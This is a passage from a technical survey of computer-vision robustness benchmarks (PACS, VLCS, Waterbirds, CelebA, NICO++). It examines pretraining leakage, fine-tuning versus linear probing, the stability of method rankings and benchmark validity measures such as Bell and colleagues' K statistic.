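| VOC 2007 | 77.2% | 73.5% | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| LabelMe | 58.1% | 66.3% | 54.5% | 64.3% |
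| Caltech-101 | 97.4% | 96.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| SUN09 | 71.4% | 71.7% | 70.8% | 71.8% |

With supervised pretraining, fine-tuning added 31 points on sketches and nothing on photos. On VOC, fine-tuning did worse than linear probing, and accuracy rose as Yu's team froze more of the network's early layers.

Yu's team also measured how far each domain is from ImageNet with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average features of two sets of images and how those features vary together. The distance is 128 for art, 149 for cartoons and 210 for sketches, and linear probing falls further behind fine-tuning as the distance grows. The team concluded that scores on photo-like domains come mostly from the pretrained weights. With MoCo-v2, linear probing no longer beat fine-tuning on any domain, which they took as a sign that less information had leaked.

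Some of these differences are small. The 0.3-point lead on PACS photos amounts to five images. On VOC the lead is 3.7 points, but each score varied by about 1.5 points between runs. The difference is clearest on OfficeHome, a dataset of household and office objects in four styles, where linear probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%, with a variation of only 0.2 points.

The MoCo-v2 results also give a rough upper limit on how much ImageNet's labels help. Without the labels, the fine-tuned average fell from 85.3% to 84.1% on PACS and from 77.1% to 76.9% on VLCS, so any leakage of class names adds at most about a point on these two datasets. The drop on OfficeHome was 8 points.

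### Is a leak the right explanation?

Fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing without any leak. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, show why with a simple network of two linear layers. Let $B$ be the pretrained feature layer, $v$ the last layer, $X$ the training inputs and $Y$ their targets. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to the features is

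$$\nabla_B \lVert XB^\top v - Y \rVert^2 = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

If no training input has a component in direction $u$, then $Xu = 0$ and the gradient along $u$ is zero. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs similar to the training data and leaves the features of other inputs unchanged. The last layer adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones, which matter in a new domain. Performance in that domain suffers most when the last layer starts from random values, as it usually does.

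Kumar's team compared linear probing with fine-tuning on ten distribution shifts. Linear probing averaged 66.2% accuracy on the shifted test data and fine-tuning averaged 59.3%, although fine-tuning was 2 points more accurate on data like the training set.

Both explanations predict that linear probing will do best where the pretrained features already suit the test images, so the link with distance from ImageNet doesn't help to choose between them. They can also both be true, since the theory assumes good pretrained features, and a network may have good features for photos because it trained on so many.

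The self-supervised results are weaker evidence than they seem. When Kumar's team compared linear probing with fine-tuning on Living-17, a set of animal pictures, the quality of the features decided which method scored higher. With MoCo-v2, which uses no labels, linear probing scored 82% and fine-tuning 78%. With the older and weaker MoCo-v1, linear probing scored 66% and fine-tuning 71%.

Two less prominent results from Yu and colleagues support the same conclusion. A vision transformer (ViT, a newer type of network) pretrained with labels got 88.6% on PACS photos with linear probing and 98.6% with fine-tuning. If leaked labels made linear probing win, it should have won there too. With SimCLR-v2, another self-supervised method, linear probing got only 32.5% on PACS photos, but fine-tuning from the same weights reached 89.7%. The weights therefore contained useful information that a single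 linear layer, at least as trained here, didn't extract.

Newer self-supervised models score much higher on PACS than older ones. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear classifiers on features from DINOv2, which learns from images without text or labels. The largest version averaged 96.1% on PACS, compared with 61.4% for linear probing with MoCo-v2. Self-supervised pretraining therefore doesn't rule out a leak.

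A first check needs no new training. ImageNet's standard thousand classes include many types of dog, bird, car and chair, but no general class for people. If leaked class names explain linear probing's lead on VOC, the lead should come from those four classes, and there should be no lead on "person".

A stronger test would change only the pretraining data. Researchers could pretrain one network on ImageNet and another on an equally large dataset without the relevant classes, then compare linear probing with fine-tuning for each. They could also train the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network, which avoids most of the distortion. If this removed linear probing's lead, distortion would be the better explanation.

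*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled test of this kind on CLIP. CLIP models learn from images and their captions to give a picture and a matching text similar internal representations. They can then do zero-shot classification, which means classifying an image with no further training, by comparing the image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

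The team sorted 200 million web images into photographs and "renditions", such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP models on 57 million images each. The table shows accuracy on test sets after the team removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
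| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half and didn't reduce accuracy on photographs. The relative drop was about the same for training sets from 4 to 57 million images. The experiment didn't include PACS, but three of the four PACS domains are renditions, so much of CLIP's accuracy there probably comes from training on similar pictures.

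### How the rankings moved

Yu and colleagues reran ten methods with self-supervised pretraining, using MoCo-v2 for a ResNet-50 and MoCo-v3 for a vision transformer. They ranked the methods by average accuracy over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, DomainNet and NICO++. The table shows seven of the ten. Fishr and SagNet both try to make a network work the same way across domains.

| Method | Rank with ImageNet labels | Rank with MoCo-v2 | Rank with MoCo-v3 |
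|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CORAL | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fishr | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| SagNet | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| ERM | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Representation self-challenging | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Group DRO | 8 | 10 | 8 |

SWAD stayed first, including when the team trained networks from scratch on the two largest datasets. Fishr and SagNet fell from just above ERM to just below it. These changes in rank look large partly because the scores are so close. With MoCo-v2, Fishr ranked two places below ERM but scored only 0.3 points lower (65.4% against 65.7%). Representation self-challenging led ERM by 2.2 points, which is harder to dismiss, although its score on PACS varied by 1.9 points between runs.

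Yu's team argue that the new rankings are better because they agree more closely with those from training from scratch. The rank correlation with the from-scratch results is 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3, against 0.26 for label-based pretraining. None of these correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires about 0.65 with ten methods, and the differences between them could be chance. The new protocol also changed other things, including the number of settings tried for each method. The experiment shows that rankings can change with the starting weights, but we can't tell from it how much of the change is due to a leak.

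### Test images that the pretrained model already matches

Teterwak and colleagues examined the question image by image. They took an open version of CLIP and, before any fine-tuning, measured how similar it made each test image to the text "A photo of a" followed by the correct class. Their alignment score is the cosine similarity of the two representations $f_I$ and $f_T$,

$$\frac{\langle f_I(\text{image}),\, f_T(\text{text})\rangle}{\lVert f_I(\text{image})\rVert\,\lVert f_T(\text{text})\rVert}.$$

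They called images scoring at least 0.21 well matched and those between 0.15 and 0.21 badly matched. They dropped images below 0.15, where they had found many wrong labels, and a few above 0.4, which tended to have the class name written in the picture. Then they trained each method in the usual way and scored it on the two groups separately.

CLIPood and MIRO are fine-tuning methods that keep the network close to its pretrained state, and MPA averages the network's weights over training. The last row shows a model also trained on images from the test domain.

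| Method | PACS, well matched | PACS, badly matched | VLCS, well matched | VLCS, badly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 98.5% | 81.4% | 95.9% | 80.2% |
| ERM | 87.1% | 76.9% | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| SWAD | 94.6% | 79.1% | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| CLIPood | 97.7% | 87.2% | 92.5% | 80.7% |
| MIRO with MPA | 98.1% | 87.8% | 91.0% | 80.3% |
| Also trained on the test domain | 97.8% | 92.9% | 93.8% | 92.4% |

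All the methods do worse on the badly matched images. The difficulty of these images explains only part of the gap, because the model that had trained on the test domain lost 5 points on PACS and 1 on VLCS, whereas ERM lost 10 and 9. On VLCS, the best method beat the original CLIP model on these images by just half a point, so training on the other three domains barely helped.

Fine-tuning reduced accuracy on well-matched images, most clearly for CLIPood on PACS. CLIPood corrected 70 of CLIP's mistakes on these images but introduced 179 new ones. On badly matched images, it corrected 62 and introduced 15. Overall, CLIPood, one of the strongest methods in the comparison, classified 62 fewer images correctly than CLIP, the model it started from.

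Teterwak's team also found exact copies of some PACS images in LAION-400M, the web collection used to pretrain this version of CLIP. But similarity to a LAION image predicted accuracy poorly. When they split the test images by similarity to their nearest neighbour in LAION, accuracy on PACS was 97.2% for the more similar images and 95.6% for the rest, while on VLCS it was slightly lower for the more similar images. How well the pretrained model links a picture to its class name seems to matter more than whether a similar picture was in the pretraining data.

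Their split was made with CLIP, but it also separates easier images from harder ones for DINOv2, which got 97.1% on the well-matched PACS images and 85.0% on the others. The team attribute this to similarities between the two models' pretraining data. Some of the badly matched images may also be difficult for any network.

### Do PACS and VLCS still separate methods?

The table compares average accuracy for different pretrained models. The zero-shot result for CLIP's ResNet-50 comes from *Vicinity-Guided Discriminative Latent Diffusion for Privacy-Preserving Domain Adaptation* (2025), and the zero-shot result for CLIP's large vision transformer comes from *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026).

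| Pretrained model | Training on the other three domains | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | Whole network | 36.3% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | ERM | 85.3% | 77.1% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | None | 90.7% | 80.1% |
| Open CLIP, ViT-B/16 | None | 97.0% | 82.4% |
| Open CLIP, ViT-B/16 | ERM | 85.2% | 77.9% |
| Open CLIP, ViT-B/16 | CLIPood | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | Last layer | 96.1% | |
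| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | None | 98.5% | 83.8% |

The highest PACS and VLCS scores, from October 2026, come from a model that wasn't trained on either dataset. It combines several text prompts and several views of each image. On PACS it misclassified one of the 1,670 photos. Judging by its score on each domain, almost 90% of its roughly 210 errors were on sketches. The VLCS score covers 7,510 of the 10,729 images, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others.

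PACS still separates methods that preserve CLIP's features from those that don't. Fine-tuning CLIP with plain ERM lowered its accuracy by 12 points. Methods that preserve the features differ little in score and have little room to improve. In Teterwak's comparison, MIRO, CLIPood and three similar entries scored between 96.4% and 97.2%, and a model trained on the test domain scored 97.2%.

VLCS leaves more room for improvement, but methods have gained little on it. CLIPood beat zero-shot CLIP by one point. With CLIP's ResNet-50, changing only the wording of the prompt raised the VLCS score from 76.0% to 80.1%, a larger gain than most specialised methods achieve over ERM. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) argues that current benchmarks have too few classes and images to evaluate models like CLIP properly.

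Many researchers avoid the problem by keeping the older networks. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) still uses an ImageNet ResNet-18 on both datasets to compare its results fairly with earlier ones. This leaves room for methods to differ, but the ranking applies to a network well behind the best available.

### Why VLCS scores stay lower

LabelMe lowers the VLCS average. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports an average of 80.0% on VLCS with a pretrained ResNet-50, about one point above SWAD, with 99.1% on Caltech-101 and 64.0% on LabelMe. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) reports averages between 83.4% and 83.9% from changing only a few thousand of a network's parameters, but accuracy on the weakest domain stays at 68%.

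LabelMe remains difficult even for larger models. Between the randomly initialised AlexNet of 2020 and the large CLIP model of 2026, accuracy rose from 53.5% to about 95% on PACS sketches, but only from 59.2% to 71.4% on LabelMe. The 2026 method's extra prompts and views raised accuracy on SUN09 from 66.4% to 77.8% but slightly lowered it on LabelMe.

Albuquerque and colleagues point out that the objects in LabelMe are often small and surrounded by larger things that don't belong to the labelled class. Teterwak's team found a similar problem in SUN09, where the badly matched "car" images often showed historical buildings. Across most of their datasets, smaller objects had lower alignment scores.

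Most of the missing accuracy on VLCS has little to do with a change of domain. CLIPood got 83.4%, which is 16.6 points short of a perfect score. The same kind of network got 87.9% when its training included the test domain. That is 4.5 points higher than CLIPood, and the other 12 points would be missing even without a change of domain.

The images that Teterwak and colleagues dropped account for much of this. They make up 12.4% of VLCS and 3.1% of PACS. The model trained on the test domain got 92% to 94% of the remaining images right, so it must have got only about half of the dropped ones right. Wrong labels can't fully explain these errors, because the team found them in at most a third of the dropped images they checked. In many of the others, the labelled object is probably small or only one of several in the picture.

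### Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds overlaps more directly with ImageNet. The download page for CUB, the source of its birds, warns that some of the photographs are also in ImageNet and that a pretrained network may have trained on part of the test set. ImageNet's classes also include waterbirds such as albatrosses, pelicans and mergansers, and landbirds such as goldfinches, jays and indigo buntings, so a pretrained ResNet-50 has already learned to tell several waterbirds from several landbirds.

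Overlap between ImageNet and the test images probably raises every method's score more than it changes their order, since nearly all of them start from the same network and the overlap helps with birds on either background. Researchers could search for near-duplicates and rescore existing models without the affected test images. CelebA is less exposed to this problem because ImageNet has no classes for hair colour.

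The choice of pretrained network can matter more than the choice of method. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA with a better pretrained network and a retrained last layer. Retraining the last layer of the usual ResNet-50 gave 91.1% on Waterbirds. The 6-point gain is ten times the spread between the four leading methods in the comparison by Jo's team. On CelebA, 92% is only a point above the best result in that comparison, a difference well within the sampling error for 180 images. But LaBonte and colleagues found that scaling up the pretrained model helped the worst group only when they also balanced the classes appropriately.

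The 97% is suspiciously high. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93% on waterbirds on land, because the dataset mislabels three landbird species (a meadowlark, a towhee and a pewee) as waterbirds. To reach 97%, a model has to call more than half of these mislabelled birds waterbirds. A stronger network may be better at recognising birds, but part of its lead on this benchmark must come from learning the wrong labels for these three species.

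## Do the benchmarks agree on which methods are best?

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, group DRO beats ERM by 26 points on the worst CelebA group and by 9.5 points on the worst Waterbirds group. In DomainBed, with training-domain validation, it trails ERM by about a point on PACS and VLCS. Rankings can differ even between Waterbirds and CelebA. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, scores 9 points higher than ERM on Waterbirds but 5 points lower on CelebA. The rankings differ partly because the datasets pose different problems.

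### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets: six of images, two of text and four of medical records or X-rays. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then trained the best combination three times with different seeds. They repeated this with group labels for training and validation, for validation only, and for neither, training over 10,000 models in total.

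They distinguish four ways in which the training data can differ from the test data, and six of the 12 datasets combine two or more of them. The table lists the differences for Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++, a set of photographs showing 60 kinds of object in six kinds of surroundings.

| Kind of shift | Problem in the training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with one label, but not in the test data | Yes | Yes | No |
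| Attribute imbalance | One value of the attribute is much rarer than another | Yes | No | Yes |
| Class imbalance | One class is much rarer than another | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unseen attributes | Some classes have no images with a certain attribute | No | No | Yes |

To measure the strength of a spurious correlation, they use the normalized mutual information between attribute $A$ and label $Y$,

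$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each variable, and $I$ is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The score is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Waterbirds scores 0.67, and the next highest score among datasets with a known attribute is 0.13. CelebA scores 0.11. Waterbirds is therefore an extreme case, even among datasets researchers chose for this kind of problem.

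Yang's team found that current methods reliably improve on ERM for spurious correlations and class imbalance, but help little with attribute imbalance and not at all with unseen attributes. To find out why, the team balanced the data either while training the network's features or while training its last layer. The table shows how much this changed worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, averaged over the datasets where each kind of shift dominates.

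| Kind of shift | Balanced features | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

These averages each cover only a few datasets, but they fit the evidence from last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and CelebA, where ERM's features were good enough but its last layer was not. They also suggest that this result won't hold on every dataset. Of the four, unseen attributes most resemble the problem in PACS and VLCS, where specialised methods have also gained little over ERM.

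### What a higher worst-group score can cost

A method that finds more of the blond men in CelebA may also call more dark-haired people blond. These errors barely affect worst-group accuracy, because the people who aren't blond form two very large groups in which accuracy stays high. But they lower the precision for "blond", which is the share of the people a model calls blond who really are blond. Worst-case precision is the lowest precision for any class.

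The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, 2,480 blond women and 17,302 people who aren't blond. Consider two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men classified correctly | 60% (108) | 90% (162) |
| Blond women classified correctly | 94% (2,331) | 96% (2,381) |
| Others wrongly called blond | 4% (692) | 9% (1,557) |
| Precision for "blond" | 77.9% | 62.0% |
| Average accuracy | 95.4% | 91.6% |

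If model B's mistakes on people who aren't blond are spread evenly over men and women, its worst-group accuracy is 90%, against 60% for model A. Model B classifies 104 more blond people correctly than model A, but it also misclassifies 865 more people who aren't blond. Real results are similar. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% and a worst-case precision of 76.4%. Last-layer retraining raises the accuracy to 90.4% but lowers the precision to 63.2%.

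Worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision tend to rise together in Yang and colleagues' Waterbirds results, even though Yang and colleagues call the relationship a fundamental trade-off. Across the 19 methods they list, the correlation between the two scores is 0.79 on Waterbirds and −0.58 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 91.0% and worst-case precision from 60.7% to 77.5%.

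The likely reason is that Waterbirds has two minority groups. A model that relies less on the background recognises more waterbirds on land and mislabels fewer landbirds on water as waterbirds, which raises precision. In CelebA, a method can score well just by predicting "blond" more readily. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. In a medical test, for instance, a false alarm may do little harm or may lead to a risky operation.

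### Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, used these published scores to measure how closely the methods' results on one dataset match their results on another. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the scores on two datasets rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining (DFR), was second-worst on NICO++.

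Bell and colleagues used the results in which every method had group labels in both training and validation. Yang's team selected the models for these results by worst-group accuracy on the test set, to find the best that each method could do. The table shows the correlations from these scores, with and without the method that changes each correlation most. MMD makes a network's features similar across groups.

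| Datasets | Group labels | All methods | Leaving out one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and CelebA | Training and validation | 0.38 | 0.70 (without MMD) |
| Waterbirds and NICO++ | Training and validation | −0.15 | 0.18 (without DFR) |
| Waterbirds and NICO++ | None | 0.39 | −0.12 (without DFR) |

Waterbirds and CelebA agree fairly well once MMD is left out. It got 83.9% on Waterbirds and 24.4% on CelebA, far below ERM.

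The negative correlation with NICO++ is weak evidence. With 19 methods, a measured value of −0.15 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.57 to 0.33. The measured value is negative only because of DFR, which was the best method on both datasets when no method had group labels. DFR's poor result with group labels may come from a shortage of data. It fitted a last layer for 60 classes to 8,726 validation images, with at most 25 from each group, and its average accuracy was also lower than ERM's, at 75.6% compared with 84.5%.

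Even a real disagreement between the Waterbirds and NICO++ rankings would not be a reason to distrust Waterbirds. NICO++ has hardly any spurious correlation, and some of its groups have no training images, so a method could be excellent at removing a misleading cue and still do badly on NICO++.

### How many images decide the NICO++ ranking?

NICO++ has 360 groups, one for each kind of object in each kind of surroundings, and Yang and colleagues set aside up to 50 test images for each. With so few images per group, accuracy on the worst group is noisy. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods again, group DRO got 33.33%, sampling the groups equally got 35.56%, and focal loss, which gives less weight to images the model already classifies well, came first with 37.78%. These scores would match 15, 16 and 17 correct images out of 45, so a single image could separate each method from the next.

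These numbers are a forty-fifth apart. They are what three runs would average if each run scored either 33.3% or 40%:

| Method | Scores that fit the average | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 33.33% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 33.3%, 33.3%, 40% | 35.56% |
| Focal loss | 33.3%, 40%, 40% | 37.78% |

The worst group must have fewer than 50 images, because accuracy on 50 images moves in steps of 2 points and can't equal 33.3%. If the same group scored worst in every run, it had 15, 30 or 45 images, and the difference between 33.3% and 40% is one, two or three of them. In that case, equal sampling beat group DRO because its model classified one to three more images correctly in a single run. If different groups scored worst in different runs, they could be even smaller. For example, 33.3% could be one correct image out of three, and 40% could be two out of five.

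Method rankings on NICO++ differ between the published scores and the experiments by Bell's team. Focal loss came first in the team's experiments but tied for fifteenth of 19 in the published scores. Rankings on Waterbirds were more stable, though the top method also changed. DFR leads the published scores with 91.0%, while LISA led the new experiments with 87.0%. LISA trains on blends of images chosen so that the attribute no longer correlates with the label. DFR must therefore have scored at least 4 points below its published result in the new experiments. Bell's team selected models on validation data, which may explain some of the drop.

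### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet:

- **ERM has to fail.** An ERM model should be much less accurate on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy over groups.
- **Methods have to score differently.** They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over methods.
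- **Similar benchmarks have to agree.** Two benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank methods similarly, and two that pose different problems should agree less.

Testing for agreement requires some way to tell which benchmarks are similar. Mutual information won't do, because it considers only how often attribute and label occur together. If someone replaced every Waterbirds background with random noise, the background labels would still be just as informative, but a model could no longer use them. Bell and colleagues therefore compare two trained models. One is an ordinary ERM model, $M_{\text{ERM}}$. The other, $M_{\text{RW}}$, has the same design but trains with each image weighted by the inverse of its group's size, which penalises it for using the misleading cue. Their statistic is

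$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the images and correct labels of the worst test group. A high $K$ means that the reweighted model explains those labels much better, so the misleading cue was a large part of the difficulty. Near zero, the cue hardly mattered, or reweighting didn't help.

Waterbirds has a $K$ of 1.32 and CelebA 2.39. Summing the logarithms over hundreds of images would normally give far larger numbers, so these are probably averages per image. If so, the reweighted model on Waterbirds typically gives the correct label 3.7 times the probability that ERM does, such as 75% instead of 20%. For CelebA the factor is about 11. CelebA's $K$ is higher even though its attribute is much less informative about the label, which fits the earlier evidence that class imbalance also makes blond men harder to classify. Reweighting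 by group corrects for both class imbalance and the attribute's correlation with the label, so $K$ can't separate their effects.

The table shows the three measures for some of the benchmarks. The last column shows how much the correlation between two benchmarks' scores falls for each unit of difference in $K$. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors. ImageNetBG tests object recognition on images with swapped backgrounds.

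| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread over groups (ERM) | Spread over methods | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

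By these measures, Waterbirds and CelebA are valid benchmarks, ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements, and the text dataset MultiNLI fails the last one. Bell and colleagues don't set a cutoff for any requirement. This matters little for ImageNetBG but more for Waterbirds, which separates methods only about half as well as MultiNLI. They also say nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, whatever its scores, because of its gender label.

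### Does K measure the right thing?

Several checks support $K$. In Waterbirds, $K$ rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between background and bird, and also when they added noise to the birds, which left the background as the easier cue. It fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Across all the datasets, the values of $K$ from group DRO had a correlation of 0.97 with those from reweighting, and changing the learning rate or batch size gave correlations above 0.9.

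They also made a new dataset, Citybirds, using the Waterbirds script and the same group sizes. It shows birds in front of either streets and city centres or farms and fields. Its $K$ is 1.32, the same as for Waterbirds.

Citybirds differs from Waterbirds only in the choice of backgrounds, so comparing the two also indicates how much agreement to expect between benchmarks. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the four methods with published scores on both.

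| Method | Waterbirds | Citybirds |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | 87.0% | 88.5% |
| Reweighting by group | 86.7% | 90.5% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 85.6% | 88.2% |
| Group DRO | 84.8% | 89.5% |

LISA ranks first on Waterbirds and third on Citybirds, while group DRO moves from last to second. The usual worst group has only 642 images, so the standard error of each score is over a percentage point, and chance could explain much of this change in ranking. If new backgrounds are enough to reorder these four methods, a different order on CelebA is weak evidence about whether CelebA and Waterbirds measure the same thing.

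Calculating $K$ requires group labels for both the training images and the worst test group, so researchers can't use it on a new dataset without them. Bell and colleagues also found that $K$ worked less well when they introduced errors into some of the labels.

$K$ also depends on how well the ERM model does. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% on the worst Waterbirds group with a carefully tuned ERM model and 87.6% with reweighting, so a $K$ based on those two models would probably be far below 1.32. The checks with other settings don't rule this out, because Bell's team always changed both models together instead of finding the best settings for each.

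Finally, $K$ depends on reweighting, which is one of the methods being ranked. A high $K$ means that reweighting beats ERM on the worst group, so two benchmarks with a high $K$ will agree about that, and probably about similar methods, almost by definition. On MultiNLI, Idrissi's team found that group DRO beat ERM by about 10 points but reweighting beat it by only 2. MultiNLI's low $K$ may therefore reflect a weakness of reweighting, so it doesn't prove that the misleading words are harmless.

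### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

To choose a method for a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest calculating the dataset's $K$, finding the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and using the method that does best there. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one. They compared it with the simpler rules of using the method with the best average over all benchmarks (group DRO) or over only the valid ones (equal sampling of groups). Coloured MNIST contains digits in misleading colours, and Dollar Street contains household objects from different regions of the world.

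| New dataset | Group DRO | Equal sampling | Best method on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% (from CheXpert) |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% (from Citybirds) |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% (from Waterbirds) |
| Coloured MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% (from Waterbirds) |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% (from Coloured MNIST) |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% (from MetaShift) |
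| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% (from Citybirds) |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% (from NICO++) |
| Mean | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

Bell and colleagues count five wins out of eight for the rule of choosing a method based on the closest benchmark. One of the five, on NICO++, is a tie, because this rule and the one it was compared with both chose equal sampling. On CelebA, the rule beat group DRO by 0.19 points, which is equivalent to classifying one more blond man correctly in one of three runs. On average, the rule did half a point worse than always using equal sampling, mainly because of its loss on MetaShift.

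Even the closest benchmark can be quite far away. CelebA's closest benchmark is CheXpert, whose $K$ is more than one unit lower. The most convincing result is for Waterbirds, where the recommendation was based on Citybirds, which uses the same bird images, but few people with a new dataset will find a benchmark that shares its images.

In the same experiments, reweighting by group, equal sampling and group DRO all had high worst-group accuracy that varied little between benchmarks. So did classifier retraining, which refits an ERM model's last layer on balanced data. Three of these four methods are simple forms of balancing. The disagreement between benchmarks therefore matters less for choosing a method than for judging a paper's claim that its method ranks first.

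### Accuracy on the line

The main doubt about PACS and VLCS is whether they test resistance to misleading cues at all. It starts from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), in which Miller, Taori and colleagues tested a wide range of models on data like the training set and on data from a different source, including satellite images and new versions of ImageNet. Models that did better on the familiar data almost always did better on the unfamiliar data too. On a suitably scaled plot, the points for each model lay close to a straight line.

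This is good news for anyone who trains models, since ordinary improvements then carry over to new data. But it is a problem for robustness benchmarks, because models that rely more on a misleading cue should do better on familiar data and worse on new data.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude that a dataset can't be used to test whether a method removes spurious cues if models' accuracy on familiar data correlates strongly with their accuracy on shifted data. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on those cues, and show that the correlation disappears under these conditions. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition: the link between cue and label must reverse or become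 much less reliable in the new data.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a model goes by the cue on a share $w$ of the images and recognises the object on the rest, with accuracy $c$. The cue is right for 90% of images from the training domains and for a share $q$ of images from the new one. The model's accuracies are

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} = (1-w)\,c + 0.9\,w, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,c + q\,w.$$

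| What differs between the models | Cue right in the new domain | Accuracy on training domains | Accuracy on the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the cue ($w$ from 0 to 0.5, $c$ = 80%) | 85% | 80% to 85% | 80% to 82.5% |
| Reliance on the cue ($w$ from 0 to 0.5, $c$ = 80%) | 30% | 80% to 85% | 80% to 55% |
| Recognition of objects ($c$ from 70% to 90%, $w$ = 0.5) | 30% | 80% to 90% | 50% to 60% |

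In the top row, the cue is a little less reliable in the new domain but still better than the model's own recognition, so using it raises accuracy in both domains. A method that removed the cue would lose accuracy, and the benchmark would rank it below ERM. In the middle row, using the cue lowers accuracy in the new domain, and the line slopes downwards.

In the bottom row, the cue is just as harmful, but all the models rely on it equally and differ only in how well they recognise objects. The models fall on a perfect rising line, 30 points below where they would be if the new domain were no harder. Whether a line appears therefore depends on the models compared as well as on the dataset. A rising line is strong evidence against a benchmark only if some of the models rely on the cue much less than others.

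### Which datasets are on the line?

Salaudeen and colleagues examined leading datasets for testing generalization to new data and found the pattern in most of them. In the abstract of a later version of their paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change the link between cue and label.

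OoD-Bench's results for PACS are consistent with this. Its estimate of the correlation shift in PACS was zero, so PACS can test whether a model copes with an unfamiliar style, but it is a poor test of whether a method has unlearned a cue whose correlation with the label reverses. On VLCS, choosing ERM models by their accuracy on the test domain instead of the training domains gained only 0.1 points. This fits a linear relationship between the two accuracies, since models that did well on the training domains were already close to the best choice.

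On PACS, plotting models' accuracy on the training domain against their accuracy on another domain doesn't always produce a line. Between sketches and photos, models with nearly the same accuracy on the training domain can differ widely on the other one, so the points form a vertical band and training-domain accuracy doesn't help in choosing a model. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) relates such patterns to the size of the shift. The two accuracies rise together when the shift is small, but a larger shift makes more features misleading and tends to break the link.

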